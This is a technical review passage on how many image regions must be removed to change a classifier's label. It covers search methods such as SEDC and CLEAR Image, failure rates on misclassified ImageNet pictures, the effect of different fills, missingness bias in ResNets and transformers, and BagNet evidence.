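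CLEAR Image finds overdetermined cases by fitting an equation to the scores of many edited versions of an X-ray. Each diseased segment contributes a fixed amount to a total z, and the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For one X-ray, the healthy version has z = −4.9, a score of about 0.01. Putting the diseased segment 9 into it adds 11.7 to z, which makes z = 6.8 and raises the score above 0.99. Adding segment 11 instead also raises the score above 0.99, so either segment is enough. White and colleagues point out that a linear equation like the ones LIME fits can't represent this. If each segment contributed 0.99, the two together would give 1.98, and no score can exceed 1.

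By this test, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined. The figure depends on how closely the fitted equations match the network, since CLEAR Image reads the sufficient segments from the equation. The numbers of replacements are more direct. CLEAR Image tests every combination of up to four segments, so for its own segments and healthy fill these are true minimums:

| Segments replaced to reach "healthy" | Share of X-rays |
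|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 24% |
| more than 4, or none found | 5% |

About 83% of the X-rays therefore needed at least two replacements, but only 17% counted as overdetermined. Some of the gap comes from the definition, which counts only single segments that can each push a healthy X-ray above 0.99. If either segment 11 alone or segments 3 and 4 together can preserve the label, changing it takes two replacements, but only segment 11 counts. In other X-rays, the evidence may be spread across so many segments that no single one is enough to produce the label, and removing one leaves enough to preserve it.

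## Why do some images resist the search?

SEDC rarely fails when any new label counts. Vermeire and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to check for unnecessary segments, and in every picture it found a set of segments whose removal changed the label. Reaching a chosen label is harder. SEDC-T, the version with a target class, failed on about one picture in seven when they gave it 15 seconds per picture to turn wrong labels into correct ones.

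A search can fail for three reasons. It may run out of time or classifier calls before it finds a set of regions whose removal changes the label, even though one exists. A faster computer helps only if it ran out of time. If the search is for a particular new label, there may be no combination of removals that produces it. Or there may be no combination that changes the original label at all.

### Telling the failures apart

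A single classifier call can show that a picture has a flipping set. If the label changes when every segment is removed, the full set of segments is a flipping set, so a smallest one must exist too. Kelly and Chockler use this argument to conclude that every picture has a flipping set, but it assumes that the fully covered picture gets a different label, and they mention elsewhere in the paper that it may get the same one. In that case, a monotone classifier would have no flipping set for the picture, because showing more of the picture could never lose the label. A real network might still change its label when only part of the picture is covered.

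With a constant fill, covering the whole picture should rarely fail to change its label. All fully covered pictures are then identical, so the network gives them the same label, and only pictures that already had that label keep it. With a blur, full covering leaves a blurred version of the photograph, which may well keep its label. Kelly and Chockler filled removed pixels with zeros, and in their tests on three collections, including about 4,000 ImageNet pictures, they never had to remove a whole picture to change its label.

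Labels that mean something is absent are a more likely cause of trouble. Covering healthy tissue in a brain scan doesn't normally create a tumour, so the label "no tumour" tends to survive. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes masking as less informative for tumour-free scans, because masking is meant to locate a tumour, and constructs altered images for them instead.

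No single call to the classifier can settle whether a target class is reachable, because the fully covered picture has only one label, which is unlikely to be the target. Proving that a target is unreachable would mean testing all 2^37 edited versions of a 37-segment picture, which would take the laptop about 250 years at 17 calls a second, so in practice "unreachable" means that a long search didn't find the target.

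### The 2,121 misclassified pictures

For each of the 20 labels in their ImageNet collection, Vermeire and colleagues found the five wrong labels that MobileNetV2 gave most often. They ran SEDC-T on all 2,121 images with those mistakes, using the correct label as the target. It reached the target in 1,831 cases (86%) and failed in 290 (14%).

Some of these failures must have come from the time limit. At 17 calls a second, the search can make about 255 calls in 15 seconds, enough to remove seven of 37 segments if it never goes back to an earlier set. In the 200-picture benchmark, where SEDC always succeeded, Vermeire and colleagues report that it took longer than LIME and SHAP in extreme cases. LIME and SHAP averaged 27 and 33 seconds, so a few of those SEDC searches would have failed under a 15-second limit.

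In 289 of the 290 failures, SEDC-T found an edit that narrowed the gap between the original class's score and the target's. Vermeire and colleagues conclude that it is almost always possible to get closer to the correct label. But the gap can also narrow when the original class's score falls and the target's doesn't rise. For example, a picture might start with the original class, "desktop computer", at 0.70 and the target, "mouse", at 0.05. After several removals, "desktop computer" might be at 0.30, "mouse" at 0.04 and "fly" at 0.35. The gap has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.26, although the score for "mouse" has fallen and "fly" now has the highest score.

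A search can guard against this by giving more weight to the target class's score. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a greedy search that scores the rise of the target class and the fall of the original class separately. Weighting the target four to one worked best. They chose the weights to improve a network they then trained on the edited pictures, so it isn't clear that the same ratio would make more searches succeed.

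SEDC-T would probably achieve less than 86% with arbitrary targets. Each target was the correct label, so the image normally contained the object the network was supposed to recognise. The wrong labels were also common confusions, such as "minivan" for a beach wagon, and wrong labels usually have weak support, since networks need larger sufficient sets to produce them than to produce correct ones. Removal alone would presumably fail much more often to change a correct "chihuahua" label to "toaster".

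### How much the failure rate varies

The published class table lists successes for each of the 100 confusions. Adding them up by correct label gives these five highest and five lowest failure rates (computed sums):

| Correct label | Pictures | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 165 | 72 | 44% |
| Rugby ball | 74 | 19 | 26% |
| Soccer ball | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Military uniform | 94 | 16 | 17% |
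| Barrow | 77 | 13 | 17% |
| Warplane | 90 | 5 | 6% |
| Beach wagon | 229 | 12 | 5% |
| Pencil sharpener | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| Envelope | 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Beacon | 82 | 1 | 1% |

Computer mice make up 8% of the pictures but a quarter of the failures. Without them, the overall failure rate would be about 11%. Most rows are based on only 40 to 90 pictures, so chance could explain a difference like the one between 17% and 26%, but not the difference between 44% and 1%.

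The rates also vary within a label, depending on what the network mistook the object for:

| Correct label | Network's label | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Desk | 36 of 57 |
| Mouse | Desktop computer | 27 of 65 |
| Mouse | Notebook | 4 of 10 |
| Mouse | Laptop | 4 of 15 |
| Mouse | Computer | 1 of 18 |
| Military uniform | Bearskin | 13 of 33 |
| Military uniform | Pickelhaube | 2 of 15 |
| Military uniform | Rifle or assault rifle | 0 of 35 |

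Vermeire and colleagues identify desk, desktop computer and bearskin as the main confusions with at least ten pictures and a success rate below 70%. The notebooks above and rugby balls labelled "baseball" are smaller confusions that also meet both criteria. The search failed on 6 of the 11 rugby ball pictures.

### A mouse on a desk

Vermeire and colleagues inspected the failures by hand. Every failed picture of a mouse labelled "desk" or "desktop computer" contained both the mouse and the object the network named, so the network's label was arguably right. ImageNet allows one label per picture, and for these it was "mouse". The mouse was only a small part of the scene, so the search had to remove much of the desk or computer before the label could change to "mouse".

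Removing many segments one after another takes many calls to the classifier. If the mouse occupies two of 37 segments and the search has to remove 20 of the others, it needs at least 550 calls, or about 32 seconds on the laptop. Vermeire and colleagues show one picture for which SEDC-T needed 38 seconds to change the label from "desktop computer" to "mouse". That is long enough for roughly 650 calls, which would remove 27 of 37 segments.

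Another picture labelled "desktop computer" never became "mouse", even without a time limit. When only the segments containing the mouse were left, the network labelled the picture "fly". Plain SEDC would have counted this as a success, because the label had changed. The search didn't reach "mouse" because the network could not recognise the mouse by itself. The mouse may have been too small, or the network may normally rely partly on the desk and keyboard around it, which the search had blurred away. Some other combination, such as the mouse and part of its surroundings, might still have produced the right label, since image classifiers aren't monotone. But removing segments can only uncover evidence already in the picture, and this picture may not have contained enough.

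The class table gives some support to this explanation. A desk usually fills much of a photograph, and "desk" was the hardest label to turn into "mouse". A rifle takes up little of a picture of a soldier, and SEDC-T removed the "rifle" label every time. The pictures labelled "computer" were also easy, possibly because the full class name is "computer keyboard", and a keyboard covers less of the picture than a desk.

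However, having two objects in one scene isn't enough to cause a failure. SEDC-T failed on only 3 of 33 warplanes labelled "aircraft carrier" and 1 of 38 beacons labelled "breakwater", even though aircraft carriers and breakwaters are large and presumably appear alongside the warplanes and lighthouses. A plane or a lighthouse may stand out more than a mouse. Bearskins are harder to explain by size, because the tall fur hat is compact. But guardsmen wear it with a uniform, so the network may treat the uniform as evidence for the hat, and removing that evidence would also remove the target.

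### What should make a picture difficult?

**Score margin.** A label with a larger lead should take more removals to change, but class scores can make large differences in the lead look small. Softmax calculates the scores from raw outputs called logits, and the scores bunch together near the top of the range. Suppose the leader and its rival score 0.98 and 0.01 in one picture, and 0.9998 and 0.0001 in another. The score leads are close, at 0.97 and 0.9997, but the logit leads are 4.6 and 9.2, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their scores. If each removed segment reduced the logit lead by 1.5, the first picture would change its label after four removals and the second after seven.

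Chen and colleagues measure margins in logits for this reason. SEDC instead ranks segments by how much removing them lowers the label's score, and when a label is very secure, the first few removals barely lower it. None of the SEDC experiments compares the starting margin with the number of segments removed, or with the failure rate. The closest evidence is that blanking a square changes wrong labels far more often than correct ones.

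A small target object can make an image resist the search because most of the picture supports something else. A small object behind the *original* label should make the search easier, since one or two segments may cover it completely. Vermeire and colleagues based their account of the mouse pictures on inspection and didn't measure the area of any object. The central masks on traffic signs showed that position matters too.

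When an image has several separate sets of regions that are each sufficient for its label, a removal has to damage all of them to change the label. Chockler and colleagues show a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, which a ResNet50 still labels "bus". ReX found two peaks of responsibility, one on each side of the person. The stronger peak was around the rear tyre, but the other side of the bus contained a sufficient set of its own.

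Such a picture needs more removals and also gives a greedy search less guidance. While the second region is intact, removing the first may hardly change the score, as in the overdetermined chest X-rays. SEDC would measure a drop of about zero for each region, which gives it no basis for trying that pair before the others. It might then spend many rounds on segments with slightly larger drops that don't lead to a label change.

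Vermeire and colleagues link slow searches to scattered evidence but don't report measuring how scattered the evidence was. Shitole and colleagues counted separate sufficient sets in ImageNet pictures, but they didn't run SEDC on those pictures to see whether it took longer when there were more sets.

Each round of the search takes more calls when the image is divided into more segments. With 255 calls, a search that never restores a removed segment can remove ten segments out of 30 but only six out of 45. The segments are also smaller, so covering the same object may take more of them.

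The published running times suggest that the number of segments explains little of the variation among Vermeire and colleagues' pictures. Occlusion's running time should be roughly proportional to the number of segments. The standard deviation of that time over the 200 benchmark pictures was about a sixth of the mean, which implies that the number of segments typically varied by about as much. The standard deviation of SEDC's running time was almost as large as its mean, and most of that spread must come from how many rounds each picture needed.

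**Texture.** The same fill can remove more from some pictures than from others. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, point out that blurring may barely change snow or still water but can change fur considerably. If a label depends on snow, the search may blur all of it and leave the evidence largely in place. They use this to argue for choosing a fill that suits the problem, but don't report how often it makes a search fail.

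### Success rates under a fixed budget

How far a search gets in 15 seconds depends on the computer, and Vermeire and colleagues note that parallel processing or better hardware would speed it up. A limit on classifier calls would be easier to compare across computers. It would also help to know how many images the search failed on, which studies of small edits don't always make clear.

Hinns and Martens blur or replace one named segment at a time and record every change of label. Their tables show how often each kind of segment, such as "grass" or "watermark", caused a change. A picture is left out of the table if no single segment changes its label. In their introductory example, the percentages are shares of the successful edits, so "watermark 50%" could mean 500 of 1,000 pictures or 5 of 10. In *Multi-Modal Counterfactual Explanations for Image Classification*, Dams, Hinns and Martens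 try combinations of segments to explain more pictures, which suggests that single segments failed to explain a noticeable number of them.

Kuriabov and colleagues compare the sizes of the edits that three methods, including SEDC, made to 50 misclassified flowers, but they don't say whether every search reached the correct label. Their robustness test is more informative about failures. For each picture and target class, they run the search with several penalties on the size of the edit and keep the smallest edit that works, so they can calculate the success rate for any size limit without searching again. They report each target class separately because an average would hide a class that was never reached. In a toy example with four classes, points from one class could reach a second class in 74% of cases, a third in 14% and the fourth in none, all under the same size limit. These searches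 change pixel or feature values freely, so their success rates don't carry over to removing regions.

The same method would work for SEDC-T. If researchers recorded how many calls each successful search took, one run would give the success rate at 100 calls, 200 calls or any other limit. Chen and colleagues instead limit the number of rounds, which also doesn't depend on the computer. Their search stops when the label changes or after it removes a set number of regions. A limit of 20 worked best, but they tuned it for the accuracy of the retrained network, so it is weak evidence of how many pictures need more than 20 removals.

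Outside image classification, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports success rates for budgets of 100, 200 and 300 simulation runs in environments with different numbers of obstacles. With 100 runs, an existing method called DeCaF succeeded in as few as 80% of cases in one environment, while random search succeeded every time in several. The paper therefore also plots how far each result lies from the original situation. Image searches need a similar measure of distance from the original image, because removing half of a photograph at random will often change its label.

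## How much does the count depend on the method of removal?

The fill that replaces a removed region can itself change the label. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show this with a photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "freight car" with a score of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowers the score to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003. The background may hold some evidence for the label, such as rails, but hardly more than the car itself. When a generative model fills the same gaps with plausible scenery, the score falls less, so the grey shapes themselves probably cause much of the drop.

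A fill can make the count too low by adding evidence for another label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raw output for "freight car" is 2 higher than the output for "crossword puzzle", and that one region contributes 0.5 of that lead. Removing the region should leave "freight car" ahead by 1.5. But if the black patch that replaces it adds 1.8 to "crossword puzzle", the label changes and the count is one, although the network hardly relied on that region. A fill can also make the count too high by leaving some of the evidence in place, because the search then has to remove more regions.

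### What each fill leaves and adds

Filling a region with a constant colour removes all the detail inside it but adds a flat area with sharp edges. If the region follows the outline of an object, the object's silhouette remains. "Average colour" can mean the average of the training images, of the image being classified, or of the region itself. Using the region's own average preserves its overall colour, so a removed patch of grass stays green.

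Replacing every pixel with a random colour (noise) destroys the detail but adds a fine texture that photographs rarely contain. Blurring keeps the colours and large shapes and adds few edges. Simple inpainting fills the region only with more of its surroundings, while a learned generator draws new content, which can hide the silhouette but may include new objects.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four ways of filling in a removed region on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation network to outline each bird, filled in the outline, and ran Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on the result.

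| Fill | Pictures still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Learned generator | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Each fill covers the whole bird, yet the network still names the right species for more than a quarter of the blurred birds. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that the generator removes evidence more effectively than blurring or greying. They also say that blurred or greyed objects are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. This is true of blurring, but the ratio for greying is 1.5.

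Noise left even fewer correct labels than the generator did, although the bird's shape is still visible in the noise. Low accuracy can mean that a fill removed the evidence thoroughly, or that it pushed the network towards another label. We can't tell from this test which happened, so it doesn't show that noise is the best way to remove a bird.

Blurring leaves considerable information in an image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 correctly classified images, the correct class still had an average score of 0.32. Presumably, some of these images kept their labels even with every region removed this way.

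Vermeire and colleagues chose blurring because it is subtle, but a fill that alters little also tends to leave more evidence in the image. This is a drawback when measuring how many regions a label depends on, and a stronger fill might have lowered their counts further. Blurring's effect still depends on which segments are blurred. In their benchmark, blurring the same number of segments, chosen instead by LIME, SHAP or occlusion, changed the label less than half the time.

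### Networks that can leave a hole

A convolutional network slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it can't skip a region. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token that carries the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete the tokens for a region and run the network on the rest without filling in the region.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used this to study missingness bias, their term for errors that come from the fill. They trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called ViT-S, and tested them on 10,000 validation pictures, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed more and more patches, blacking them out for the ResNet and deleting their tokens for the transformer. In separate runs, they removed patches at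 random, most salient first, or least salient first, with the same patches removed in the same order for both networks.

When half the patches were removed at random, the ResNet's labels were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet also changed its labels quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, while the transformer usually kept its labels even with large parts of the image missing. Jain and colleagues plot these rates but don't list them.

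They also measured how closely each new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, the ResNet's new labels had little connection to the image, while the transformer's were still related to the old ones. In one example, the ResNet labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer kept "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug".

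These results could simply mean that the transformer needs less of the picture, so a better test is to vary which patches are removed. Jain and colleagues ranked the patches with LIME and removed the top ones. The ResNet's label changed at about the same rate whether they used its own ranking, one made for the transformer or a random one. The transformer's label changed fastest with its own ranking, and the random ranking had little effect. So with small black patches, the number removed affected the ResNet's label much more than the choice of patches did. The ResNet's LIME rankings also depended heavily on the fill colour. Rankings made with eight different colours agreed only slightly more than random rankings would.

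Filling the removed regions with the average colour, a random colour or noise instead of black gave much the same results. Blurring them reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. The bias also appeared in the convolutional networks ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

The transformer's advantage has two sources. It kept its labels better than the ResNet even when Jain and colleagues blacked out its patches, so part of the advantage comes from the network itself. Deleting the tokens preserved the labels even better, and because the network was the same, that further improvement must come from avoiding the fill. Deletion still leaves some information, though, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and the network could in principle detect the shape of the gap.

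Retraining the ResNet with half the patches blacked out made its labels much steadier, while retraining the transformer with half its tokens missing had little effect. But the retrained ResNet is a different network, so its behaviour doesn't show what the original relied on.

Bias from the fill is probably weaker for the small edits in SEDC searches. Jain and colleagues' published examples are missing 75 patches, or 38% of the picture, while the median SEDC edit covers about 5%. Scattered patches also add more edges than one compact region. Sixteen 16-pixel patches cover the same area as one 64-pixel square, but their outlines total 1,024 pixels rather than 256. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches, and in the traffic-sign experiments a single blank square near the border caused few errors. None of these experiments measures what share of one-region and two-region label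 changes comes from the fill.

### Filling holes from a generative model

Without deletable tokens, the standard that Covert and colleagues defend is to average the network's output over everything the region might have contained. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, write this as

p(c | v) = E[ p(c | v, r) ],

where v is the visible part of the picture, and r is a possible content for the hole, drawn according to how likely it is given v. Their method, FIDO, approximates those likelihoods with a generative model that proposes the content.

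FIDO gives each part of the picture its own probability of removal. At each step, it draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, has the generator fill the holes, and runs the classifier on the results. It then uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. After 300 steps, which take about a minute on a graphics processor, the probabilities form a map of the regions that matter. Each mask either removes a pixel or keeps it, so FIDO avoids the half-removed pixels found in the learned masks that Fong and Vedaldi introduced.

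Chang and colleagues' method can aim for either deletion or preservation, which correspond to Dabkowski and Gal's destroying and sufficient regions. They saw more irrelevant specks in the deletion maps, especially when the fill was the average colour. They suggest that deletion is too easy because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes is enough, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom. They therefore used preservation for their remaining experiments.

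That is a problem for counts of label-changing regions, because the search for a set that flips the label works by deleting regions. SEDC also tests dozens of edits and stops at one that works, which favours edits where the fill happens to help change the label. Requiring a particular target class should reduce the problem, since the fill would have to resemble evidence for that class.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills: average colour, blurring, random colours, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two learned generators. Maps made with the stronger generator had the smallest share of their area outside the box around the labelled object. In a second test, they replaced pixels in 1,533 correctly classified pictures, following the order given by each map, and counted how many it took to lower the class score by a given percentage. It took the fewest pixels with maps made using the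 stronger generator.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the second test favours that generator, because it also supplied the replacement pixels. But the maps from the weaker generator and the nearby-pixel average also did better than those made with average colour, blurring or random colours, even though none of these fills matched the one in the test. This suggests that a fill that takes account of the surroundings helps to locate compact evidence. The test can't show whether such a fill raises or lowers the number of regions that must be removed to change a label, because it used one fill for every map and measured scores, not label changes.

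### When a plausible fill restores the evidence

If the hole covers only part of a freight car, a good generator will complete the car, as Agarwal and Nguyen's did. This result is right by Chang and colleagues' formula, because the rest of the picture makes the missing part predictable, so the region adds little information. But the classifier may still depend on those pixels.

Suppose a network recognises a chihuahua only by its left eye, scoring 0.9 with the eye present and 0.2 without it. If the rest of the face leads the generator to draw a left eye nine times out of ten, the average score after removing the eye is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The eye looks unimportant, although it is the only region the network uses. A search with this fill would have to remove enough of the face that the generator no longer drew an eye, so the count would be higher than with a grey patch.

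Generators can also add evidence where there was none. When Agarwal and Nguyen had the generator replace everything except the bird in 50 bird photographs, it put feathers and beaks into the background. The generator had learned to fill a hole by continuing its surroundings, which works well when the hole covers the object and background surrounds it. A small segment in the middle of an animal is harder to remove because more of the animal surrounds it. Whether the label changes then depends partly on what the generator learned from its training pictures.

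With artificially assembled pictures, there is no need to guess what was behind a removed object. Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset, for example, consists of a car and another object pasted onto a background. Researchers can remove the object and restore the actual pixels behind it, which is impossible with an ordinary photograph.

### Removal inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied the effect of removing evidence after the network has begun processing an image. In UrbanCars, they removed the extra objects from some pictures and replaced the backgrounds of others. They also replaced backgrounds in Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. These replacements look natural but aren't neutral, because putting a water bird on land, for example, adds evidence for "landbird" as well as removing evidence for "waterbird".

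Wang and Lu ran the original and the edited picture through the same network. At a chosen layer, they copied the internal values at the removed item's location from the edited run into the original run, then let the remaining layers finish. They repeated this separately for each layer and calculated

W = (z_original − z_copied) / (z_original − z_edited),

where z is the raw output for the original label. If z is 8 for the original picture and 5 for the edited one, a copied run that gives 5.3 has W = 0.9, so the copying undid 90% of the item's effect. A run that gives 7.7 has W = 0.1.

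An item counts as "locked in" when W is 0.2 or lower at three successive layers. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the collection and the network. It began at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the layers, in both a ResNet-50 and a transformer. In 80% to 89% of cases, the item's influence had begun to spread to other locations before W collapsed. Once the influence has spread, overwriting the original location no longer removes it.

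The paper's experiment treats the edited picture as free of the removed item, so W is 1 by definition when the removal happens in the input. It therefore doesn't test whether a blanked part of a photograph still influences the classifier, which is how the subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", could be read. The result matters more for edits to feature maps, such as the region swaps described earlier. Replacing one cell late in the network may leave evidence from that part of the picture in other cells, so a count of swapped cells isn't a count of image regions.

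Some of the lock-in also follows from the design of the test. Transformers of this kind normally compute the label from a separate class token, which Wang and Lu never overwrite, so changing the other tokens after the last layer can't affect the label. The study also includes only items whose removal lowered z by at least 0.5, whether or not the label changed.

### Segment size

An object that covers 10% of a picture takes up about 20 of Jain and colleagues' 196 patches, five squares of a 7-by-7 grid, or four of 37 average-sized segments. In a 3-by-3 grid, it could fit inside one square. Removing the whole object could therefore count as removing one region or 20. A count of one could mean that the network depends on a small detail, such as a dog's nose, or that the removed region contained the whole dog.

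Cutting every segment into four can raise the count as much as fourfold, even though the smallest area that changes the label stays the same or shrinks. Let k be the smallest number of original segments whose removal changes the label, and j the smallest number of quarters. Removing all the quarters of those k segments produces the same edited picture as removing the segments whole, so j is at most 4k. If the classifier is monotone, meaning that removing more of the image never restores the original label, j is also at least k, because the j quarters lie inside at most j original segments, and removing those segments whole would change the label too. Real image classifiers aren't monotone, so cutting the segments could also lower their counts.

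This argument assumes that the fill doesn't depend on where the cuts are. Filling each segment with its own average colour breaks that assumption, because the fill preserves more detail when the segments are smaller. If each segment were a single pixel, this fill would remove nothing.

The shape of the segments also matters, but segments that follow the outlines in a picture don't solve the problem of the fill. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with SLIC, which produces such segments. They removed 50 of the more than 130 segments in each picture, and the ResNet still showed strong bias.

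Vermeire and colleagues also tried every combination of their three segmentation methods and four fills on the chihuahua photograph. The removed segments included the nose with all three segmentation methods, and with both blurring and inpainting. This suggests that different methods can find the evidence in the same place, but it is a visual comparison on a single picture, and Vermeire and colleagues don't report how many segments were removed for each combination. They propose a large benchmark of these choices as future work.

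### What to report with a count

A count is comparable with another only if both come with the following details:

- **Segmentation:** the method, its settings and the number of segments in each picture.
- **Fill:** the exact replacement, including the width of a blur, the source of an average colour, or the generator and its training pictures.
- **Area:** the share of the picture removed, because the number of segments alone doesn't give it.
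- **Model:** the network and how its makers trained it, especially whether they used masked pictures.
- **Budget:** the limit on classifier calls, the share of pictures on which the search failed, and whether anyone checked the sets for unnecessary segments.

Even the example in which the label changed from chihuahua to French bulldog doesn't include everything on this list. We don't know how much of the image the two blurred segments covered, so we can't compare the result with, say, that of a square mask covering 8%.

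Two quick checks would help separate the effect of the fill from the effect of losing evidence. One is to remove the same regions with a different fill, since a label change that happens only with black patches may be caused by the patches themselves. The other is to remove random regions of similar size and shape and report how often that also changes the label.

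## What do small edits show about reliance on small regions?

Suppose that removing two segments from an image changes its label whichever fill replaces them, but removing two random segments of the same size doesn't. This shows that the rest of the image wasn't enough to keep the original label once those two segments were removed. The network may still have used the rest, so the result doesn't show that it based the label only on a few small patches.

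In this invented chihuahua picture, each part adds a fixed amount to each class's raw output:

| Part | Chihuahua | French bulldog | Toaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rest of the dog | 8 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Whole picture | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Removing the nose changes the label to "French bulldog", by 8.5 to 8. Showing only the nose gives "chihuahua", by 2 to 0.5. The nose is therefore both a flipping set and a sufficient set, which is about as strong as the evidence from any search could be for the strong reading. The nose decides between the two breeds, but the rest of the dog supplies 8 of the 10 points for "chihuahua" and most of its lead over "toaster".

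To establish that a network ignores everything outside a small region, we would have to change the rest of the image and find that the output stays the same. In the closest measurement to this, Kelly and Chockler had to give the network about half of a picture to match the score for the full picture, so the score, at least, usually depends on much more than one small region.

### Cues behind wrong labels

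A label change is most revealing when the removed region should have had nothing to do with the label, as with the exhaust-like clouds behind the beacon labelled "missile". Vermeire and colleagues also show two revolvers that the network labelled "pencil sharpener". In both, the search blurred the cylinder, which holds the cartridges, and the label changed to "revolver". In two pictures of computer mice labelled "soccer ball", the search blurred a part of the mouse that the researchers think the network confused with the panels of a ball.

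They suggest that such cases point to biases in the training pictures and that more pictures of revolvers showing the cylinder might correct the mistake. That's plausible, but they didn't retrain the network to test this.

The search also shows only where the evidence is. "Looks like an exhaust plume" is a person's guess about what the network responded to there. The clouds may have resembled exhaust, or blurring them may have made the tower stand out more. Putting the same clouds behind other towers would help decide between these explanations. If the clouds are the cue, the network should label some of those towers as missiles too.

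These mistakes are also rare. Only 4 of the 1,212 revolvers in the collection were labeled "pencil sharpener". At most eight of the 1,806 beacons were labeled "missile", because that label isn't among the five most common wrong ones for beacons, and the fifth occurred eight times. Even if the clouds fully explain one mistake, we may learn almost nothing from it about how the network labels the other beacons.

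### Labels left after removal

When the label changes from chihuahua to French bulldog, the network gets the breed wrong but still labels the picture as a dog. This example is limited evidence, because Vermeire and colleagues chose "French bulldog" as the target. The change from colobus monkey to guenon is better evidence, because Kelly and Chockler set no target. The pixels they removed included the muzzle, and they conclude that the network uses it to narrow its label down to "colobus". In two other examples, the label changed from ladybug to leaf beetle and from wash basin to toilet seat.

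To see whether this is typical, they measured how far each new label lies from the old one in the ImageNet hierarchy, which groups classes into increasingly broad categories. The distance is the number of steps up from one label to a shared category and down to the other, so two classes directly under the same category are two steps apart. Across three networks and three collections, they report that the distance is generally not large, with a maximum of 24, but they show the full results only as plots. In an example from the far end of the range, MobileNet had wrongly labelled a picture "ox" with a score of 0.29, and the removal changed the label to "moped".

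If the label had come from the removed region alone, the new label should have been unrelated to the old one. A related label counts against the strong reading because it suggests that the rest of the picture still carries evidence about the general kind of object, as in the invented chihuahua picture.

This evidence is hard to weigh because Kelly and Chockler don't report how close the labels would be by chance. ImageNet includes many animals, so two labels drawn at random may often be fairly close. Shuffling the new labels among the pictures and measuring the distances again would give a baseline. The evidence left in the picture may also come from the surroundings rather than the object. Toilet seats and wash basins are both found in bathrooms, so the network may have responded to the room. The result also depends on how regions are removed. When Jain and colleagues blacked out scattered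 patches, a ResNet-50 predicted mostly unrelated labels.

### Small patches, but many of them

The strong reading claims both that the evidence comes in small pieces and that only a few pieces matter. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network for which the first claim is true by design, whether or not the second is. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so each final feature depends on one small square patch. The network calculates how strongly each patch supports each class, averages this over all the patches, and turns the averages into class scores. It can't use the arrangement of the patches, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle.

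With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, the network using this crude method had the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Small patches evidently contain enough information to classify most ImageNet pictures.

But a BagNet uses all of its patches. Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary networks also rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". This supports the claim that networks rely on small regions, but not that they rely on only a few. Removing a small region can still change a BagNet's label, because the top class's lead, though built from hundreds of patches, may be narrow enough that removing a few reverses it.

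Because the evidence from each patch is separate, Brendel and Bethge could find the patches that most strongly support a class. For the tench, a fish, these patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. For book jackets, they show text, which leads the network to confuse book jackets with T-shirts and websites. In one picture, pieces of green cucumber with apple-like edges led the network to label a cleaver "Granny Smith".

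Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to some extent. One test uses the fact that separate patches make independent contributions in a BagNet. If z is the raw output for a class, then masking several well-separated patches together should have the same effect as the sum of masking each one alone:

z(I) − z(I with all of them masked) = Σ [z(I) − z(I with only patch i masked)].

Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image in a regular pattern of patches, replacing each patch with its own average colour. They compared the effect of masking all the patches together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In VGG-16, the two were close when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image.

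Researchers scrambled pictures with a program that keeps local textures but destroys overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. The program doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, so this result covers only the older VGG design.

The third test used BagNet's maps of important patches to choose which small squares to mask in other networks. In VGG-16, two ResNets and a DenseNet, this lowered the score faster than masking at random, and faster than using several maps calculated from the tested networks themselves. The different networks therefore seem to use evidence from many of the same places. Each small mask again lowered the score less in the deeper networks, which is consistent with those networks combining evidence over larger distances.

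### Confident labels from scattered pixels

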